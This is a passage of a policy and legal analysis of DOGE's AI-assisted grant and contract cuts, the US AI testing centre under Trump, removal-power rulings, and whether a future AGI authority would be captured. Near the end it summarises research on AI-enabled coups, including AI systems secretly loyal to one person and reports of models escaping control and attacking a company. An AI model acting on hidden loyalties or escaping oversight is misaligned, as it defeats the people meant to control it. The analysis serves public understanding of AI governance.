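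TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than a hundred every working day. According to the headline, it got some of the law wrong. A careful lawyer could catch such errors if given time to check the tool's decisions against the statute.

The choice of test matters at least as much as the mistakes. Congress often allows an agency to make rules without requiring any particular one, so a housing regulation can be lawful and useful and still fail a test of whether a statute requires it. Someone who wants fewer regulations may think this test is the right place to start, but using it is a political choice that is presented in the spreadsheet as a legal one.

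Agencies must normally publish a proposed repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. This is a stronger check than any the contracting program faced before a contract was cancelled. The known documents describe how the tool was supposed to work. No court seems to have ruled on a repeal on the grounds that an AI drafted it.

### Grants at the humanities endowment

The case of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is much better documented, because grant holders sued and the two DOGE employees who ran the review, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had to testify. The NEH is a small agency that pays for research, archives and museums. By law, outside experts assess each application, a council advises, and the chairperson decides. The agency can normally end a grant only if the recipient fails to meet the conditions.

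In March 2025 Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from a spreadsheet and asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), which Trump had ordered the government to stop supporting. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he had no idea how ChatGPT interpreted it. He never read the applications, and he combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings from NEH staff to make the final lists.

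The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) gives many examples of projects that ChatGPT labelled as DEI. They include a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. ChatGPT gave the same label to a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses because it offered insight into Jewish thought, and to a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps because it would fill a gap in current practice and so promote "inclusivity".

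Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, should have caught these errors, but nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the reasons. On 1 April he emailed Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their money, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

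On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that cancelling the grants, worth more than 100 million dollars, was unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to do it. The government had argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. According to the Free Speech Center, McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". This matters for any agency that uses AI, because the opposite rule would let officials avoid constitutional limits by delegating to a chatbot. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists the case as ongoing, so her decision may not be final.

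The ruling helps people who had already won grants, but it does much less for the agency. In 2025 McMahon dismissed the claims about closed programmes and staff cuts because these plaintiffs couldn't bring them or a court couldn't decide them. A president who wants to hollow out an agency may therefore face a stronger legal challenge over the grants he cancels than over the experts he fires.

Better AI would have prevented some of these failures. A model from late 2026 would misread far fewer contract values than the models Lavingia used. But no model can assess a contract from pages it wasn't given, and a better ChatGPT would still have had to guess what Fox meant by DEI. A better model also wouldn't have changed what happened when McDonald pointed out the mistakes.

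### Savings and staff

Musk spoke in 2024 of cutting federal spending by at least 2 trillion dollars, and later of cutting it by 1 trillion. DOGE eventually claimed to have saved 215 billion. It itemised about 110 billion of this on its Wall of Receipts, a web page listing cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) compares that list with the government's own records.

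| What DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| 61 billion dollars from terminated contracts | Agencies had wholly or partly terminated the contracts behind 43 per cent of this sum |
| 49 billion from grants | For 96 per cent of it, nobody outside could verify how DOGE had calculated the saving |
| 113 million from leases | The listed savings added up to 53.5 million, and 108 of the 264 terminations were under way before DOGE existed |
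| 1.7 billion from IT support at military clinics and hospitals | DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone, and nothing was cut |
| 4 billion from Air Force networks | The Air Force lowered the contract's maximum value by 3.75 billion but kept the contract, and can raise the limit again |

DOGE based many of its claimed savings on the maximum that a contract allowed, not what the government expected to pay. Lowering the limit on a credit card doesn't save money unless the owner would have spent more than the new limit. In one case, DOGE claimed savings of more than 28 million dollars on a financial system for a defence security agency. The Air Force, which managed the contract, then gave the same company a new 27.4 million dollar contract, without competition, to finish the same work.

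GAO examined 21 contracts in detail and found that agencies had released 77.8 million dollars. The sample includes the military IT support and Air Force network contracts in the table, for which DOGE had claimed a combined 5.7 billion dollars. GAO didn't choose the sample to represent the whole list, so the result can't be scaled up. DOGE also understated some savings. The health department recovered about 50 million dollars from an old Covid testing contract for which DOGE had claimed nothing.

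Federal commitments on contracts, grants and leases rose from 1.97 trillion dollars in fiscal year 2024 to 2.04 trillion in 2025. They might have risen faster without DOGE, and the 2025 fiscal year had begun almost four months before Trump took office. But savings as large as Musk promised should still have been visible in these totals.

Kupor said in November 2025 that 317,000 people had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of about a tenth of its civilian employees. Some would have retired or resigned anyway, and DOGE was only one source of pressure to leave. Even so, the administration was far better at cutting staff than spending, perhaps because most federal money goes on benefits, health care, defence and interest rather than civil servants' pay.

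### Engineers against the bureaucracy

DOGE matches the definition of technopopulism unusually well. The populist half cast civil servants as the corrupt elite. In the Oval Office in February 2025, Musk called the bureaucracy an unelected fourth branch of government with more power than the people's representatives. The technocratic half was the belief that good engineers could read the payments, contracts and rules and see what was wrong without officials to interpret them. Neither half leaves much room for mediating institutions. Congress had voted for the money and expert panels had chosen the grants, but DOGE treated both as part of the problem.

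DOGE's claim to expertise was weaker than its claim to speak for the people. In Caramani's account, technocrats deserve power because they know more than the voters. Fox knew less about the grants than the officials he overruled, and Lavingia had about a day to learn how the department cared for veterans. They knew about software and start-ups, and DOGE assumed this knowledge would transfer. In this respect, its staff were more like the gifted outsiders whom Five Star admired in Italy than like Correa's planners, who had studied the subjects they worked on.

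*How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in Programmable Mutter, connects DOGE to speculation about AGI. If one thinks that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme, and that machines will soon be able to do so, human officials look like an obstacle that technology can remove. Farrell contrasts this view with that of reformers who want to free officials from pointless rules so that they can respond better to the public. Both camps talk about efficiency, but they disagree about whom the government should respond to. Farrell doesn't claim that AI explains everything, and he doubts that Vought, who had wanted to shrink the bureaucracy for years, got the idea from reading about technology.

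### Cost-cutting, oligarchy or incompetence

DOGE differed from earlier campaigns against government waste. Bill Clinton's administration also cut hundreds of thousands of federal jobs in the 1990s, partly through buyouts, but it got Congress to pass a law to pay for them. DOGE's targets were odd for an organisation that wanted to save money, since foreign aid was about 1 per cent of federal spending and humanities grants were a negligible share. Ordinary cost-cutting explains some of the cancelled leases and subscriptions, but not why DOGE checked whether grants related to diversity.

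Others see Musk as an oligarch who used DOGE for his own gain. In June 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a report on government actions that it said had profited Musk, according to *Difficulties Documenting DOGE*. Nine agencies gave GAO information on 64 DOGE staff, 38 of whom had filed financial disclosures with those agencies. Some of the rest may have filed with another employer, but the president's office provided no records, so outsiders can't rule out conflicts of interest. The CFPB is the best example for this view, because Musk had called for its abolition while his company X was preparing a payment service that the bureau might have supervised.

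That is a serious conflict, even if Musk sincerely thought the bureau was useless. But it explains only part of what DOGE did. No Musk company gained from ending a study of plastics, and the administration kept pursuing the same agenda after Musk fell out with the president. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* makes the broader charge that DOGE used AI more to consolidate power than to serve the public. It also argues that a different government could use the same technology well, for example to translate services or speed up disability claims.

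Incompetence is the easiest charge to support. Senator Gary Peters called DOGE "slapdash and deceptive" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. Peters is a Democrat who had asked for the audit, but the audit contains plenty of evidence for his criticism. Incompetence explains the false contract values and the claimed saving on a contract that nobody had cut. It doesn't explain USAID, where the administration did what it set out to do, or the decision to ignore McDonald after he had explained the errors.

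### Whose control?

DOGE's defenders say that it restored elected control of the government. They argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and that officials who quietly delay his policies are overruling the voters. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked quickly so that government employees could not stall. A spokesman for Veterans Affairs called the contract review a "commonsense precedent". The administration pursued the same goal by moving to reclassify many career officials to make them easier to dismiss.

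The complaint has some merit. Civil servants do sometimes wait for a minister or president to leave, and an elected government must be able to change policy. But Congress is also elected, and it had given USAID its separate status, funded the grants and written the rules for ending them. A president who disregards those laws is overriding the decisions of another elected branch.

The endowment's case weakens the defence further, because it is doubtful that the president was in control. Fox told McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were under "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House or the budget office, and that the claim was a tactic to save time. McDonald led the agency and the president could have dismissed him, but two aides with no legal power over the grants overruled him by pretending to have orders. Trump may well have liked the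 result. But if the aim was to make officials answer to elected leaders, aides who apparently acted without White House direction did little to advance it.

### Closed, taken over and weakened

Bauer sees both dismantling and capture in Trump's second term, and DOGE took part in both. It helped close USAID. It took over the US Digital Service by renaming it, and placed its own staff in the Office of Personnel Management and the Treasury's payment operation. But these offices already answered to the president, so by putting his people in charge he was directing them rather than capturing them, however carelessly those people handled the data.

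The U.S. Institute of Peace is closer to a case of capture. Congress founded it in 1984 as an independent body. In March 2025, DOGE staff entered its headquarters with police help. Cavanaugh, who also worked on the humanities grants, became its acting president, and most of the staff lost their jobs. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June. In December the administration put Trump's name on the building. The institute still existed in name and at the same address, but most of its work had stopped.

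Other agencies kept their purpose and much of their work but lost capacity. Veterans Affairs first planned to cut about 80,000 jobs but settled for losing around 30,000 people by the end of September 2025, mostly through resignations and retirements. Boyle, Clarke and colleagues (2026) argue in *DOGE*, a report by the Revolving Door Project, a critical watchdog, that such losses destroyed the government's ability to do its job. That was the intention at the CFPB. Trump said in February 2025 that he had "virtually shut down" the bureau, which only Congress can abolish. Yet if the claim about the deregulation tool is right, the bureau was still using its legal powers that summer to repeal its own rules.

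The administration generally closed or emptied bodies whose work it didn't want, and kept the systems that pay the bills and manage the staff. This fits the evidence from other populist governments that whether a leader keeps an agency depends more on his use for its powers than on his opinion of its experts. It is an imperfect test, because no president could have closed the payment system.

Rulers who want to use an agency's powers have usually needed officials to do the work, and those officials could delay it or do it badly. At the humanities endowment, unlike in the older cases, two outsiders used ChatGPT to produce reasons for ending more than a thousand grants in a few weeks, with little help from the specialists who understood the grants. The reasons were poor and a judge rejected them, but only after thirteen months. Cancelling grants is an easy task for this method, since a bad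 reason stops the money as quickly as a good one. Judging whether an advanced AI model is safe would be harder, because it takes knowledge that DOGE's engineers could not have got from a spreadsheet.

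## The US government's AI testing centre and the White House, 2025–2026

The few US government employees who know how to test an advanced AI model work in a small Commerce Department office, the closest existing equivalent to an AGI authority. Joe Biden's administration created the office in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains.

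Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on the centre's first change of name. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A populist would describe AI safety in roughly the same way, as a pretext officials use to control other people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, considers the renaming more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation, but the centre went on testing models.

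In a typical test of hacking ability, the testers ask a model to find and exploit a flaw in software, then record how far it gets and whether its safeguards make it refuse. In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

The centre can't order a company to hand over a model or stop a company from releasing one. It depends on voluntary agreements and has a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards.

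### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns lost the job after four days (Khanna, 2026). The department told the Daily Signal, where Mitchell's article appeared, only that it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing his hiring formalities.

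Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Khanna writes that many people blame the dispute for Burns's removal. They may be right, but there was also a reasonable objection to Burns, who would have been judging the models of a company he had just left. The same objection would rule out a large share of the people who know how to do the job.

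His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department had not said so in April, when it presented him as the centre's next director. Arvind Raman became acting director while still running the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which he had taken over three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

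### The end of most public reports

In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two presidential advisers about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026) supports the government's secret work on AI and national security, but asks it to let the centre publish where possible. He argues that companies and outside researchers learn from the results, and that the centre's public reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek helped Americans avoid unsafe models.

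Khanna asked about the same halt in August, and also asked why the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies. The halt was not complete, since the results for Kimi K3 came out in July, but that report was easy to publish because it embarrassed neither the president nor an American company.

A wish to protect American companies can't explain all of the centre's silence, however. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the findings as appropriate. Khanna cites reports that the centre had stopped publishing these findings too, though a chatbot's answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square seem unlikely to help criminals.

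### Closer to the president

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

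There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. If a warning about a model has to pass through a standards institute and then the Commerce Department, it may not reach the people who can act on it until after the release. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer. According to ABC News, some people also think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this view. Its institute grew out of a 2023 taskforce whose chairman reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and it has been much better funded than the American centre.

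But the British government didn't make its testers stop publishing in exchange. In Washington, the extra money had not arrived by November, months after the White House began helping to manage the centre. Influence that depends on access also lasts only while the president's advisers like what they hear, as Babiš's epidemiologists found. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Congress can question Kratsios and Cairncross about this because their posts require Senate confirmation, but an informal reporting line may leave few records to ask about.

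### Orders, export controls and an accord

The presidency gained power over AI while the centre was losing directors. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well models can hack and decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". According to Budd, the head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with companies and researchers. The order thus moved the main decisions about what to test and whom to tell towards security officials.

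Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system in its headline. That description is understandable, because a company that knows what happened to Anthropic's models will think carefully before turning down a voluntary review.

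Licensing under a statute would normally give a company a published standard, a written reason for refusal and a chance to appeal. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and Congress didn't design them to decide which models Americans may use. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, long enough to hurt a business but probably too short for a final court judgment. It may still have been the right decision, since Anthropic itself had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

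CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework for early access in August but not released it, and The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to give details in early November. Without a published framework, a smaller company can't look up what its model would have to pass. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the reviews have nonetheless gone ahead within the Commerce Department and have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

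In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and they signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The auditors will start work before they know the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are due a month later.

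### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October. Accounts of its leadership differ, though none disputes Jay Clayton's role. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names only Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had also just made his AI czar. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Curi interviewed Scott Kupor, the personnel chief who had announced the end of DOGE, as a co-chair. All three accounts can be right if Clayton has more than one co-chair.

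The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its members include the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary.

Several of these people come from technology investing. Kupor was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, another member and a former AI czar, co-founded a venture capital firm, and Vice President JD Vance worked in venture capital before he entered politics. It is therefore reasonable to worry about capture by the industry, but the financiers in the administration disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and a former hedge fund manager, has worked behind the scenes for some oversight, as has Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.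 Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and former Uber executive, worry more that oversight could slow development and that new rules could protect the leading companies from competition.

Kupor himself objects to rigid legislation, which he thinks could be obsolete almost at once. That is a fair objection to any law that fixes a technical threshold in the statute itself. But legislatures usually deal with this problem by creating an agency that can update its rules, so his argument supports an AI authority about as well as it supports waiting. He also told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win, but an independent regulator would need to be able to disagree with the president.

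### Why the president can fire a regulator

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the last two Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission. By law he could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same restriction. The Supreme Court overturned that decision by six votes to three, with all the Republican appointees in the majority and all the Democratic appointees dissenting.

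In the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argues that the president must be able to dismiss his subordinates. He reasons that the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to a single president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. The president needs subordinates to do this, and he has to answer to voters for what they do. Roberts also argues that the first Congress accepted this power of dismissal in 1789, when it set up the first departments, and that the Court confirmed it in a 1926 case about a postmaster.

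The 1935 judges had avoided following that earlier case by describing the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replaced their distinction with a simple test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power". The commission does this when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in federal court.

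Roberts also addressed the argument for experts, writing that freeing an agency from the president does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance" because the agency often becomes more subservient to Congress instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created such agencies to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both points can be true, since an agency can be good at its subject and still pay close attention to the committee that sets its budget.

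Roberts's reasoning gives populist presidents more power, but it isn't populist. He argues that voters should know whom to blame, and a president who lost an election would have to hand the same power to his rival. He never claims that the president speaks for a unified people or that the president's opponents are illegitimate.

An AI authority that licensed models, fined developers or sued them would clearly fall within Roberts's test. The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators on the law, notes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the Court decided only the commission's case. But it thinks Congress can probably no longer give this protection to members of any commission that uses executive power.

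The Court didn't decide how far down an agency the president's power to dismiss people extends. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. For an AI authority, this may matter more than whether the president can dismiss its head. Ordinary officials would run the tests and sign the results, and a president who could dismiss them directly would not need to replace the head.

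The ruling may also discourage Congress from creating an AI authority at all. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, observed that Congress might not have given the old agencies so much power if it had known that the president would control them. Legislators considering an AI authority now know this, and an opposition party might well prefer no licensing agency to one controlled by a president it distrusts.

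### What Congress could still protect

A body that only investigates and informs has a better chance of keeping its independence. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. Congress could therefore set up a testing institute under its own authority, with a director whom the president couldn't dismiss. The Government Accountability Office, which audited DOGE, already serves Congress.

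In return, such an institute would have to give up the power to license or fine anybody. It probably also couldn't sue a company that refused to let it test a model, because the Court treats the decision to sue on the government's behalf as executive. The auditors examining DOGE couldn't finish their work when agencies withheld records. Congress can also lose interest in its own experts, as it did when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment.

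The Congressional Research Service suggests other tools that don't limit the president's power to dismiss members. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. Suppose a five-member AI board needs four votes to license a model, and the law allows the president's party only three seats. The president could dismiss the other two members, but his three allies still couldn't license a friend's model on their own.

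The effect of the dismissals depends on whether companies can release advanced models while the board lacks a quorum. If every release needs a licence, the dismissals stop all releases, which protects the public, and the whole industry will complain to the president. But if a company may release a model unless the board objects, the president can end all oversight by firing two people.

### The Federal Reserve's exception

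The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Cook* let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve for now. The majority held that judges may review the president's reasons for removing a governor and that Cook should have had notice and a hearing. It also held that the law protecting governors from removal is constitutional. Nobody in the case had asked the justices to decide that, but Chief Justice Roberts thought that leaving it open would create doubt about one of the world's most important financial institutions.

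The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains why the outcome was different for the Federal Reserve. The first Congress set up the First Bank of the United States to maintain a sound currency, and put it under directors who answered to private stockholders. The Second Bank had similar functions and independence. Roberts took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy out of politics, and treated the Federal Reserve as the modern successor to both banks.

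Several justices found this hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Clarence Thomas would either have left the question alone or struck down the protection. Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the rulings and thought the history deserved more than a few paragraphs. Sotomayor joined the majority in *Cook*, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

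An AI authority could make a similar practical case for independence. A president facing an election might want to approve a popular model early, much as he might want low interest rates, and the harm might not appear until after the vote. But the majority relied on history, and the Congressional Research Service infers that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when other bodies ask for the same treatment. AI testing has no obvious precedent from that era. Roberts left room for functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch, but the government's AI testing has been inside the Commerce Department since 2023.

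Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so an AI authority would need both their votes to stay independent, even if the three *Slaughter* dissenters supported it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Kavanaugh stressed that the government itself accepted the Federal Reserve's independence and that doubts about it could cause turmoil in the world economy. No president has accepted the independence of an AI regulator, and no market yet depends on one. Investors may come to rely on AI licences as they rely on the central bank, but the authority would still have no eighteenth-century predecessor.

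Even the Federal Reserve's protection is limited. A governor facing removal must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president who establishes a legal cause more carefully than Trump did can still fire a governor. If an AI authority somehow won the same status, it would be better protected against a hasty removal than against one with a carefully prepared legal case.

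### Capture, hollowing out or ordinary control

Most of what the administration did to the testing centre was ordinary executive control. The centre was never independent. One president had it created inside an ordinary department, so his successor was entitled to rename it, change its priorities and choose its director. Even moving its leaders to the White House was a reorganisation within the executive branch, though the administration should have put it in writing.

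The centre is nevertheless partly hollow, with no permanent head, very little money and few recent publications. The lack of money is the weakest of these signs, because the centre was already poorly funded under Biden. The government is also active in the centre's field. Officials are reviewing the leading models, and the White House wants the centre's senior staff close at hand. The administration seems to value the centre's expertise but have little use for the centre as a source of public information.

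Burns's removal raises the suspicion of capture, as does the fact that Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. But Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, and neither episode shows that anybody changed a test result. Comparing the centre's reports on each company's models with what the government did about them would help settle the question. The government has kept those comparisons out of public view, so the charge of capture is unproven and the administration can't easily disprove it.

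### A body with nothing to defend it

The centre should have been easy for Trump to abolish, because Biden had it created, its original name contained the word "safety", and closing it presumably didn't require a vote in Congress. Trump kept it, which counts against the idea that populists automatically shut down expert bodies. But he gave up almost nothing by keeping it, and it couldn't refuse anything he wanted. It also had support in the industry, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and backing. OpenAI might be less supportive of a regulator with the power to block its next model.

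Before *Slaughter* in June 2026, the centre would have been a poor comparison for an AI authority meant to be insulated from political control. The comparison is now closer, because the president could probably dismiss the leaders of such an authority as easily as he could dismiss Burns.

An authority would still have different legal duties from a testing centre. Congress could require it to publish its tests, set deadlines for its decisions and give companies the right to challenge those decisions in court. A president couldn't lawfully cancel those duties by renaming the authority or making an informal request. He might ignore them, as the administration ignored USAID's separate legal status, but a company waiting for a licence would at least have lawyers and a strong reason to sue. The public has no such advocate when a testing centre stops publishing reports that the law never required.

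## Whether an AGI authority is likelier to be captured than abolished

An AGI authority that could demand models from companies and block their release would tempt a president far more than the testing centre does, and a technopopulist might therefore prefer capturing it to abolishing it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Technopopulists want results, and they value whatever helps to produce them.
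2. An AGI authority would hold valuable things: early access to new models, the power to license them, control over computing power, and secret test results.
3. A leader who abolished the authority would give these things up.
4. A leader who can dismiss the authority's heads at will can take it over cheaply.

If all four are true, capture offers the leader more than abolition does and costs him little.

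There is good evidence that technopopulists, like conventional politicians, want results. Correa, Babiš and Johnson all brought in experts to get things done, and Fujimori built up Peru's tax agency while cutting back most of the state. But a technopopulist sees no legitimate reason for anyone to overrule him, so he has a stronger motive than a conventional politician to keep an expert body's tools and remove its independent judgement. This is an inference, since few of the experts in these cases could overrule anybody.

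An AGI authority's powers would depend on a law that nobody has passed. Bills before Congress include licensing and testing before release, but control over computing power appears mainly in more ambitious proposals.

In the United States, *Slaughter* made it legally easy for the president to dismiss the heads of most agencies. But if the specialists resigned in protest, the authority could no longer test anything, and losing their skills might deter him more than a lawsuit.

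The premise about abolition is the weakest, because a leader can close a body and keep its powers, as Mexico's government did. Trump's administration has acquired some of the powers without an authority. By May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). *Donald Trump señala una “conspiración enfermiza” contra la IA* (Hernandez, 2026) reports Trump's claim that the government already has enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. If he is right, he doesn't need a licensing agency to reward friends or punish critics. The premise is true only of powers he couldn't easily get elsewhere, such as a statutory right to refuse a licence or a team of experienced testers.

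Even if all four premises hold, the argument shows only that a populist would keep the authority and run it, which is less than capture. Müller's account of how populists occupy the state makes capture plausible, but no one has seen it happen to an AI regulator with real powers.

### What control of the authority could be worth

An AGI authority could be worth more to a ruler than a central bank or a media council, because advanced AI might help him stay in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI systems that surpass the best human experts to seize a state. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects most likely to try, and describes three things that would help them.

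Exclusive access to the best AI models could give a political leader an advantage. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release those with the most dangerous abilities. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage. Forethought suggests that a leader with this advantage could use it for propaganda, political strategy and finding weak points in a constitution. An authority that tested models before release would have part of this advantage.

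How useful a captured authority would be to a ruler depends on how it accesses AI models. If the authority's testers use a model on the company's own servers, the company can see what they ask and cut them off. If the authority keeps a copy, a ruler who controls the authority can run the model for any purpose, such as looking for flaws in the opposition's email system.

AI could also give a ruler a workforce that obeys only him. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and Forethought treats this reluctance as a crucial check on power. In an AGI authority, AI systems might eventually do most of the testing. A director could then order them to change an unfavourable report without any employee resigning or calling a journalist. Using AI for this work would also remove the main drawback of taking over an authority, which is losing its specialists.

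The third danger is a secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project is the person most likely to build one, and it wants auditors to search models, training data and code for signs of it. An AGI authority would be an obvious auditor. If a ruler had captured the authority, he could have it certify a model that was secretly loyal to him, and the army might then buy that model in good faith. Forethought doesn't discuss this case, but it follows fairly directly from its reasoning.

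Much of this depends on abilities well beyond those of the models available when the study came out in April 2025, and its scenarios are invented. Models have quickly become better at hacking since then. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a similar swarm of models could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. But no army has replaced its soldiers with robots. So for the next few years, early access to models that can hack is a better reason to expect capture than the prospect of an obedient robot army.

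The study also isn't specific to populism, since any ambitious head of state could use the same methods. It shows why capturing an AGI authority might greatly benefit a leader, but it doesn't provide evidence that populists would be keener than others to try.

### A coalition that disagrees about AI

Trump's supporters are divided over AI, and neither side is asking for the kind of authority the argument assumes. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes a "Tech Right", which thinks regulation protects established companies and helps China, from "MAGA Populists", who distrust the technology industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes how Trump won with working-class voters but governed alongside technology billionaires.

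Steve Bannon, who helped run Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best-known speaker for the anti-industry side. On 15 September 2026 he appeared straight after Bernie Sanders at a Washington event on AI safety. He said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Sanders wants a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and models.

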